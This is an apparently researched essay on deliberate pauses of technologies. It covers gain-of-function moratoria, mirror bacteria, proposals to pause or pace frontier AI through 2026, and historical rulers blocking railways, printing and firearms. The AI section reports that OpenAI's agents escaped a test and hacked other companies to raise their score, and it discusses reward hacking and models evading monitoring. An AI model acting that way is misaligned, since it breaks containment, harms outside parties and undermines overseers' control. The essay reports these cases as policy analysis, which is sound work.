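Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new ability. The controversial ones make a dangerous virus deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the new virus would escape. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to a year.

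In October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples earlier that year, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and required a special review of such projects instead.

Only one funder had to agree to this halt, and laboratories with private or foreign money could carry on throughout. It lasted a little over three years, though about half of the affected projects were spared much of it. Nobody has convincingly estimated the value of the lost research. Supporters of the research say that it helps with vaccines and early warning, while critics doubt that it has produced much of either.

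In May 2025 President Trump ordered a second halt. Agencies had to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House wrote a new policy, and to end such funding altogether in countries such as China and Iran. The White House missed the order's 120-day deadline for the policy. NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. Many supporters of the order believe that Covid-19 came from a laboratory and fear a repeat, so the 2025 halt is a less clear example than the 2014 one of a moratorium adopted for fear of a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

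### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with every such molecule reversed.

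In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells. The key molecules of a mirror bacterium would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators could not digest it. It might therefore spread through soil, crops and people with little to stop it.

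One objection is that the organism would starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that it could live on nutrients without handedness, such as glycerol, or that somebody could engineer it to eat ordinary sugar.

Researchers thought a mirror bacterium, a cell built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, was at least a decade away, so restraint has not yet delayed its creation. Only a few laboratories have the skills to try, and they would need a lot of money, so a small number of funders could stop the work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium in 2025, but no treaty forbids the work. Little would be lost if researchers gave up only making the living cell, since chemists can make mirror-image drugs without one.

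They disagree more about the steps toward a mirror cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make those drugs cheaper but also bring a mirror cell closer. Stopping research before that step would sacrifice more of the benefits, but waiting until somebody has nearly finished a cell would leave much less time to act.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

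The best-known attempt to pause AI is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published in March 2023. It asked for a six-month halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter had more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but the leading companies kept training. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) heard from 37 early signatories, almost none of whom had expected a pause. Many had signed to get the attention of regulators and the public. One thought the letter would at least help companies justify being cautious.

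A statement in late 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly backed the work. Tens of thousands of people signed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an attempt to write such a ban as a treaty.

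The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it. The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training is low enough that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

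The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval, so a limit on computing alone would gradually stop working. They think inspectors could enforce the research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but that is still many more people than had to agree before Asilomar.

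Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, and they want it to end only after researchers have a record of solving safety problems. They admit that it would deprive people of useful AI, end the United States' lead, hurt financial markets and create powers that a government could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests first building the means to halt AI development, so that governments could do so if they later decided to.

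Some American politicians want to ban superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Proposals to slow down

Most proposals from inside the industry would slow AI development without stopping it. However, in June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). It was worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement.

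In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to raise their score. A week later more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask anyone to do so yet.

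In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their AI models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles in detail. Three of them would let outsiders see and test what companies are doing:

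- Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

The other two would directly limit the speed of development. The first would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The second would let regulators stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability until their safety measures had improved to match. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

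The waiting period is a simple version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. Ninety days might be enough to find an obvious fault in a model, but finding one that appears only after long use would require a longer extension.

#### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even an AI with the right goals might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Before passing a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, it would have to show that people could still monitor the AI.

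Altman and Brockman want to measure ability mainly by *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts text. A model's *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for the latest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability for the right token has risen from 37% to at least 45%.

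The models gained the ability to reason through problems and find security holes over that seemingly small change. Pachocki argues for using loss as the measure because it stays informative after benchmarks stop being useful. He also notes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit on loss might therefore hold back dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

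Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he points out that it does not reflect the second stage of training, called reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The ability score combines results from many tests:

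| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score rather than the intended goal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises another of Kaplan's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

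Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. A company that removed the letter from its training data would get a model that was worse at predicting ordinary text and so seemed further from the limit than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a perplexity limit as one measure among several. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors and a delay before companies use a new model to build the next.

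The larger difference between the two companies is over who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among the companies and that it leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would give those decisions to the government.

### What is in force

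None of these plans was law in early December 2026. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, but it does not limit how fast they may work. Amodei says the White House has endorsed steps similar to his plan for evaluators and has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. It has not accepted a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

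The only actual halts are those companies have imposed on themselves. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

Anthropic has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

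Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit outside evaluators. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators are not getting the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

### Whether rivals would carry on

A company or country that stops alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Even a pact between the two countries might last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up, unless the two countries could enforce it everywhere. Amodei also treats the American lead as the upper limit on any slowdown among democracies.

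A newer analysis suggests that the limit is looser than it looks, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for starting with American rules before there is a treaty.

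If China did not slow down at all, though, two or three waits of 60 to 90 days would use up a six-month lead. This is close to the worst case, since engineers could keep working with older models during the waits. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of that lead.

Evidence about the size of the US lead may not change many minds. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the worry is largely psychological, so "get ahead first" could be an excuse for never slowing down. China's government is suspicious too, and Alberto reports that it dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

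Brin thinks that none of the conditions behind Asilomar exist in AI, and that a forced halt would drive talented people into secret laboratories. He is right that a lot of money is at stake. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. But the number of actors matters less than he suggests, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips and only a few companies have enough of them. A worldwide ban still might not hold for long, because cheaper training would let more people break it.

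### The benefits people would lose

In his September essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if he is right, delaying those cures by even one year could lead to millions of deaths. A halt of several decades would do far more harm than the recombinant DNA pause, which held up a few kinds of experiment for seven months.

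Scher and colleagues answer that people would keep the AI they already have, and that companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They accept that a halt of about five years might remove much of the danger, but do not want to rely on that happening. The case for waiting also depends on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime, as in Gan's model of a pause.

It is not clear how much weight Amodei gives to the lost benefits. He opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will do a lot of good, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his main disagreement with the people who want a prohibition is about China; otherwise, it is about how dangerous the technology is.

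Several politicians think the danger justifies much stronger action. In September, Representative Ro Khanna said Amodei's plan did not go "nearly far enough" and called for criminal penalties and a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

### Whether AI companies want delay for their own benefit

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry gets the government to regulate for the industry's benefit. An established company might welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. It might also welcome a slower race, since it could sell its current models for longer before spending billions on new ones.

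Some details of Amodei's proposal count against this. According to Diario TI, he would apply the law only to frontier companies and keep them liable for harm. States could still pass stricter laws. He would also let regulators block Anthropic's own training runs. But a small company that caught up with the leaders would come under the same rules just as it became a threat to them.

On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Customers normally gain when companies compete to improve their products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

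The legal problem is hard to avoid because a slowdown protects the public only if the main competitors join it, and their joining would also do the most to protect their profits. OpenAI complains that it now makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies are following similar standards. Amodei may prefer a law because it would solve that problem without a private agreement.

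A rule may be necessary even if a company stands to profit from it. DuPont, for example, stood to profit from the treaty on CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer.

The sceptics have a better case when they question how much the companies have given up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run. In October, before its shares began trading, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing new products. The shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei's essay became news, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The blog's author still believes Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

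Outside evaluators could check the dates and find out what the staff did with the extra weeks. They would find it harder to tell whether Anthropic would have delayed the run anyway to protect a valuable model from theft.

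## Rulers who fear losing power

A company that wants to slow a technology down may be protecting its profits, as critics of the AI companies suspect. A ruler can have more at stake, because people who lose power often lose the income that came with it, and some lose their lives. A ruler who fears losing power may therefore refuse a machine that would make the whole country richer.

### What a ruler compares

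In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain that some rulers do not welcome innovations that would raise output and tax revenue, because those innovations could also make them easier to replace. They call this the *political replacement effect*, after *Arrow's replacement effect*, the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that an established monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because the new product displaces the monopolist's own profits.

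Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and would collect 120 with a new technology. The ruler multiplies each income by the chance of still being in power to receive it:

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without the technology | Chance with it | Expected income without | Expected income with | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if nothing changes | 95% | 75% | 95 | 90 | Block |
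| Safe either way | 99% | 97% | 99 | 116.4 | Adopt |
| Unsafe either way | 50% | 45% | 50 | 54 | Adopt |
| Safe from rivals at home, but facing a foreign enemy | 60% | 75% | 60 | 90 | Adopt |

With these incomes, a ruler gains from blocking the technology only if it would cut the ruler's chance of survival by more than a sixth. A ruler who is safe either way risks almost nothing by adopting it, and one who may well fall in any case might as well take the extra money. The foreign enemy changes the ruler's choice because a backward country is easier to invade, so blocking the technology is no longer safe.

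Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several ways an innovation could weaken a ruler. It may enrich merchants or manufacturers, who can then spend more on competing for power. It may also make unrest harder to predict. A ruler who knows that two provinces out of ten are rebellious can send the whole army to those two, but if new industries could cause unrest in any of the ten, the army has to cover them all. Finally, a ruler who rose to power by being good at governing the old society may be no better than anyone else at governing the new one.

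In the full model, the chances of survival depend on the citizens, who know that any new ruler would adopt the technology. Replacing a ruler usually costs them something, and the exact cost varies with luck. Let *a* be the average cost if the ruler adopts, as a share of output. If the ruler refuses, the average cost is *g* times as large, because nothing has disturbed the ruler's position. But citizens are also readier to replace a ruler who refuses, since they would gain 20% in output. The chances of keeping power are then

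with the technology: 0.5 + *a*

without it: 0.5 + *ga* − 0.2

and neither can go below zero or above one. If *g* is 3, the ruler's choice changes twice as *a* rises:

| Ruler's advantage, *a* | Chance with the technology | Chance without it | Expected income with | Expected income without | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 60 | 30 | Adopt |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 72 | 60 | Adopt |
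| 0.2 | 70% | 90% | 84 | 90 | Block |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 96 | 100 | Block |
| 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 108 | 100 | Adopt |

Rulers with strong competitors adopt new technology because citizens would probably throw them out for refusing, and very secure rulers adopt it because they expect to survive the upheaval. Rulers in the middle have reason to block it, because they have a position worth protecting and could lose it. If *g* is 1, change does not weaken the ruler at all, and no ruler blocks it.

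Blocking also becomes more attractive when a ruler has income that the technology would not increase, such as dues from serfs. If the ruler in the first table who is unsafe either way received another 100 a year from serfs, refusing the technology would be worth 100 (half of 200) and adopting it 99 (45% of 220), so this ruler should block it too.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the people who gain from a new technology cannot credibly promise to compensate a ruler for accepting it, because a ruler who has lost power cannot make them keep the promise. They therefore think the fear of losing power blocks more innovation than the fear of losing money. Landowners whose rents fall can still tax the new factories if they control the government. Britain's landed aristocracy, which stayed powerful into the twentieth century, did not resist industrialisation even though it hurt land values.

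The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured *a* or *g* for any real ruler. Acemoglu and Robinson class British landowners as secure, American politicians as insecure, and the Russian and Austrian monarchs as somewhere in between, but they already knew which countries had industrialised early when they did so. To account for Ottoman sultans and Chinese emperors, who look extremely secure, they have to add that these rulers either stood to lose a great deal from change or were in more danger than they seemed. Complacency is another common explanation for China. The theory is flexible enough to fit almost any history. Better evidence would be a case in which a ruler gave fear of revolt as the reason for refusing a technology, and the technology spread quickly once the refusal ended.

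### Austria's railways and factories

Austria's Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", according to the historian Jerome Blum, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote. He also turned down the banker Salomon Rothschild's first application to build a line because he thought the line would endanger absolute monarchy, according to *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, an article on Habsburg history. Officials under Francis worried that factories would create a class of workers open to revolutionary ideas. In 1802 his government banned new factories in Vienna, and the ban lasted several years.

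But the refusal probably delayed railways only briefly. Francis did not object to rails as such, since *Second Railway in Continental Europe* records that in 1824 he granted the exclusive right to build a horse-drawn line. He died in 1835, the year Belgium opened the continent's first steam passenger line. His successor, Ferdinand I, approved Rothschild's railway, and by 1839 trains were running from Vienna to Brno. Building the line took some of those four years, so the emperor's fear does not account for all of them.

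Acemoglu and Robinson say that the government kept to Francis's policies until the revolution of 1848. But in December 1841 it ordered a large publicly funded railway programme, according to *Österreichische Bundesbahnen GmbH*, a history of the state railway company. Private investors had lost interest, and neighbouring countries were extending their networks. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, pressure from abroad makes adoption more likely, although the neighbours in this case seem to have been more of an economic worry than a military one.

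The government also found ways to have railways without giving up control. At first, passengers had to collect a permit from the police the day before they travelled, get it stamped at their destination and hand it back when they returned. The builders of one Vienna station had to keep it low, so that guns in the nearby arsenal could fire on the city centre during an uprising.

If Austria's rulers had seriously held back industry, output should have risen faster after the 1848 revolution. In *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?*, Cvrcek looked for sudden changes in trend in 259 sets of annual figures from 1815 to 1875. He found only weak evidence that the revolution started an industrial take-off. Growth in coal mining, for instance, did not change noticeably. Earlier economic historians had reached the same conclusion.

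Cvrcek did find sharp changes in education and publishing. Before 1848, censors read publications in advance, and officials discouraged new technical schools. The 1848 revolution failed, and absolute monarchy had returned by the end of 1851, but many of the new freedoms survived. The number of secondary schools teaching technical subjects rose from 9 in 1850 to 31 in 1860. Scientific and technical journals published about three times as many issues in the late 1850s as in the mid-1840s.

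Cvrcek then compared districts of Bohemia, one of the empire's most industrial regions, using surveys of steam engines from 1841, 1847, 1851 and 1863. Steam power grew fastest in the districts that gained most from the new schools and freer information. If he is right, the monarchy delayed industry mainly by limiting what people could learn, and less by refusing particular machines. Fear of revolt would still be the underlying cause, because censorship was part of a policy to preserve public order.

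The new schools also raise a problem for the theory. The emperor had just defeated a revolution and could have closed them, but his government opened more. Apparently he either did not see technicians as a threat or thought their economic value was worth the risk.

### Russia's railways

Acemoglu and Robinson say that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I (1825–1855) because the state feared that railways would help revolutionaries move around. They quote his finance minister, Count Kankrin, complaining that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age".

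Nicholas approved at least three railway lines. The first ran 23 kilometres from St Petersburg and opened in 1837. RailStaff's *History of Russian railways part 1 the tsars* (2015) reports that he approved the second, from Warsaw to the Austrian frontier, for military reasons. The money ran out in 1842, the Treasury took over, and the line opened in 1848. It was first used to carry troops to crush an uprising in Hungary. The third line, from St Petersburg to Moscow, was 644 kilometres long and opened in 1851.

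The tsar was also keener on railways than his officials. *The First Main Line in Russia* (Levin, 2021) describes how Nicholas approved the Moscow line in 1842 against the advice of all his ministers and put his heir in charge of the committee overseeing it. The article marks an anniversary of the line and is generous to the tsar, but it quotes Kankrin's objections at length, and they are mostly practical. He thought a railway from St Petersburg to Kazan was several centuries premature. He argued that Russia had too little coal, so the engines would burn its forests, and that the army would need a huge number of wagons that stood idle in peacetime. Owners of canals and stagecoaches also objected because they would lose business.

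Kankrin may have had both practical and political objections. But Nicholas, who had the most power to lose, wanted the railway, which doesn't fit the theory well. Still, a ruler who fears what a technology might do can try to own it instead of banning it. Nicholas insisted that the state pay for and own the Moscow line, even though German bankers had offered to raise the money.

The evidence of deliberate delay is stronger for factories. Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *Why Nations Fail* (2012), describes an 1849 law that forbade new spinning mills and iron foundries in Moscow, at a time when revolutions elsewhere in Europe had alarmed the authorities.

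Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and the next tsar, Alexander II, freed the serfs and had railways built. The network grew from about 1,000 kilometres in 1855 to more than 20,000 by 1880. The model predicts this response to a foreign threat. But poverty could also have kept the network small before the war, as it did when the Warsaw line ran out of money, and by the 1860s foreign investors were much more willing to pay for Russian railways. Fear may explain part of Russia's delay, but the evidence does not show that it explains most of the delay.

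### Is the fear justified?

Rulers had some reason to fear machines. The best evidence comes from the English countryside, where farm labourers rioted more than 3,000 times between 1830 and 1832. People called these the Captain Swing riots, after the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters.

One of the rioters' targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from the rest of the plant. Labourers had earned up to half of their winter income by doing this by hand. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 machines.

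In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with the machines and 13.6% of those without. This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or some other difference between parishes may have led to both the machines and the riots.

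Caprettini and Voth avoided this problem by comparing parishes with different soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and wheat was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. They also had far fewer riots in 1830–32, though before 1830 they had been no more peaceful than other places. It is hard to see why heavy soil would start to reduce unrest in 1830, except through its effect on the number of machines.

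By this method, each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler estimates. The larger figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one, so each machine in the data probably represents several real ones.

The machines led to less unrest where workers could find other jobs. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had kept animals. A government worried about unrest could therefore help workers find other jobs instead of stopping the machines.

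The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The riots still helped bring about political reform, and in 1832 Parliament gave more men the vote. Landowners lost some power but went on dominating the government for decades, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect of a very secure elite.

Other rulers fared worse. The Ottoman sultan Selim III began to modernise his army and finances in the 1790s because he feared Russia. Soldiers and religious leaders who stood to lose from the changes deposed him in 1807. In Russia, rapid industrialisation created the urban working class that went on strike in 1902 and joined the revolution of 1905. But the Romanov dynasty survived for about sixty years after the Crimean War and fell in 1917 while losing another war. Without railways and factories, the dynasty might have fallen sooner.

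Rioters can also delay a technology themselves. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an earlier version of the threshing study, reported that areas with riots adopted new technology and took out patents more slowly for decades afterwards. The summary of the published article leaves this finding out, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence linking machines to riots.

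### The Ottoman printing press

The Ottoman ban on printing, the most famous example of fearful rulers stopping a technology, may never have happened. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s, a few decades after Gutenberg, and Selim I repeated the ban in 1515. The first Ottoman press for books in Turkish opened only in 1727 and published its first book in 1729, so the ban, if it happened, would account for a delay of more than two centuries.

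Nobody has found either decree. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe that Ottoman writers picked up in the nineteenth century and historians repeated in the twentieth. She concludes that the surviving sources do not support it. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes her objection that scholars who ask why the Ottomans did not print still assume that print would have transformed their society.

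People did print in the empire during those centuries, but not in Arabic letters, which Muslims used for Turkish as well as Arabic. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes this gap to the sultans' dependence on religious scholars. The scholars told people that the sultan was their rightful ruler, which made people more willing to pay taxes. The scholars' authority rested partly on their control of religious learning, which cheap books could have weakened. European rulers had come to rely less on the Church by the time printing arrived, so they had less reason to restrict printing.

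A simple formula gives the sultan's revenue:

revenue = constant × *θ* × e^(−*cθ*)

Here *θ* measures how fully society uses the new technology. A value of 1 means no use, and output rises in proportion to *θ*. *c* measures how quickly the technology reduces people's willingness to pay taxes. (Coşgel and colleagues give *c* the opposite sign.) Suppose unrestricted printing would double output, so that *θ* could reach 2. The sultan should allow unrestricted printing if *c* is below 0.5 and no printing if *c* is above 1. Between those values, revenue is highest when *θ* is 1/*c*. If *c* is 0.8, the sultan should stop at 1.25, and society would get a quarter of the possible gain.

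This account also explains why the Ottomans quickly adopted guns, which made the army stronger and so made taxes easier to collect. A general hostility to new things cannot explain why they took up guns but not the press. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, rulers block technology because they fear being overthrown, whereas here a ruler may block it just because it would make ruling more expensive.

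The permission for the 1727 press fits the theory fairly well. The empire's highest religious authority approved the printing of most books but excluded Islamic law, theology, commentary on the Quran and the sayings of the Prophet, the subjects in which scholars had most to lose. He also appointed three judges to check the printed books for mistakes.

But the scholars' later actions make them look less like opponents. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that they helped run the early presses. After the first printer, İbrahim Müteferrika, died in 1747, most of the people who revived his press came from the upper ranks of the religious establishment. A professor at a religious college directed the new Imperial Press, which opened in 1797 mainly because schools needed textbooks. Scholars may have accepted printing because they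 could control it, or they may never have objected much.

The slow growth of Ottoman printing after 1727 is the best reason to doubt that rulers were the main obstacle. The sultan's decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, but Ottoman printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the following century, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. Müteferrika published just 17 titles. If official hostility had been holding back a large demand for printed books, many more should have appeared once it ended. Few people could read, skilled copyists already supplied those who could, and Arabic type was expensive because most letters change shape with their position in a word.

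The delay may still have done harm. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* shows that Ottoman lands had far fewer presses by 1700 than the rest of Europe, and argues that the slow spread of printing held back education for centuries. That could be true whether or not the sultans were to blame for the delay, and low literacy may have been a cause of the shortage of presses as well as a result.

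### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths learned to copy them, and within a few decades armies were using thousands of them. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the country then turned back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers who took power after 1600, brought gunmaking under central control and required makers to get permission for each order. Orders dwindled, and many smiths went back to making swords.

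Perrin gave several reasons why Japan turned away from guns. A farmer with a gun could kill a samurai who had trained all his life, and the samurai were a large and powerful class. Swords had a special place in Japanese culture. The islands were also hard to invade, so the country could manage with weaker weapons. Perrin wrote the book during the Cold War and hoped readers would draw a lesson about nuclear arms. The book is still the best-known argument that a society can give up a military technology it has mastered.

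Historians of Japan have found that people did not give up guns. Both the shogun's armies and the rebels used them in the large Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Lords kept stocks of guns, and samurai schools taught shooting. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell describes how farmers used guns to scare off or kill the boar and deer that ate their crops. Officials registered these guns and treated them much like farm tools. In some places, villagers owned more guns than the local samurai.

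The shoguns regulated guns without abolishing them, probably in part out of fear. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the main danger to the regime came from the great lords, who had their own armies. The shoguns also limited how many castles those lords could have and kept them from building large ships. A ruler who wanted to prevent another civil war had an obvious reason to keep track of who was buying weapons.

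Japan did miss two centuries of improvements to guns. Its soldiers still used matchlocks, which they fired with a burning cord, long after European armies had adopted better mechanisms. Regulation may have contributed to this, but so did peace. After the Shimabara Rebellion, Japan fought no major war for more than 200 years, while European states fought one another frequently and paid for better guns. The two causes are hard to separate because the shoguns' controls helped keep the peace.

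The delay ended quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. Faced with a foreign threat, both the shogunate and its rivals began buying and making modern weapons. The shogunate fell in 1868 to lords who had armed themselves this way, as it had long feared, but by then refusing modern weapons would have left Japan open to attack.

### The Soviet computer network

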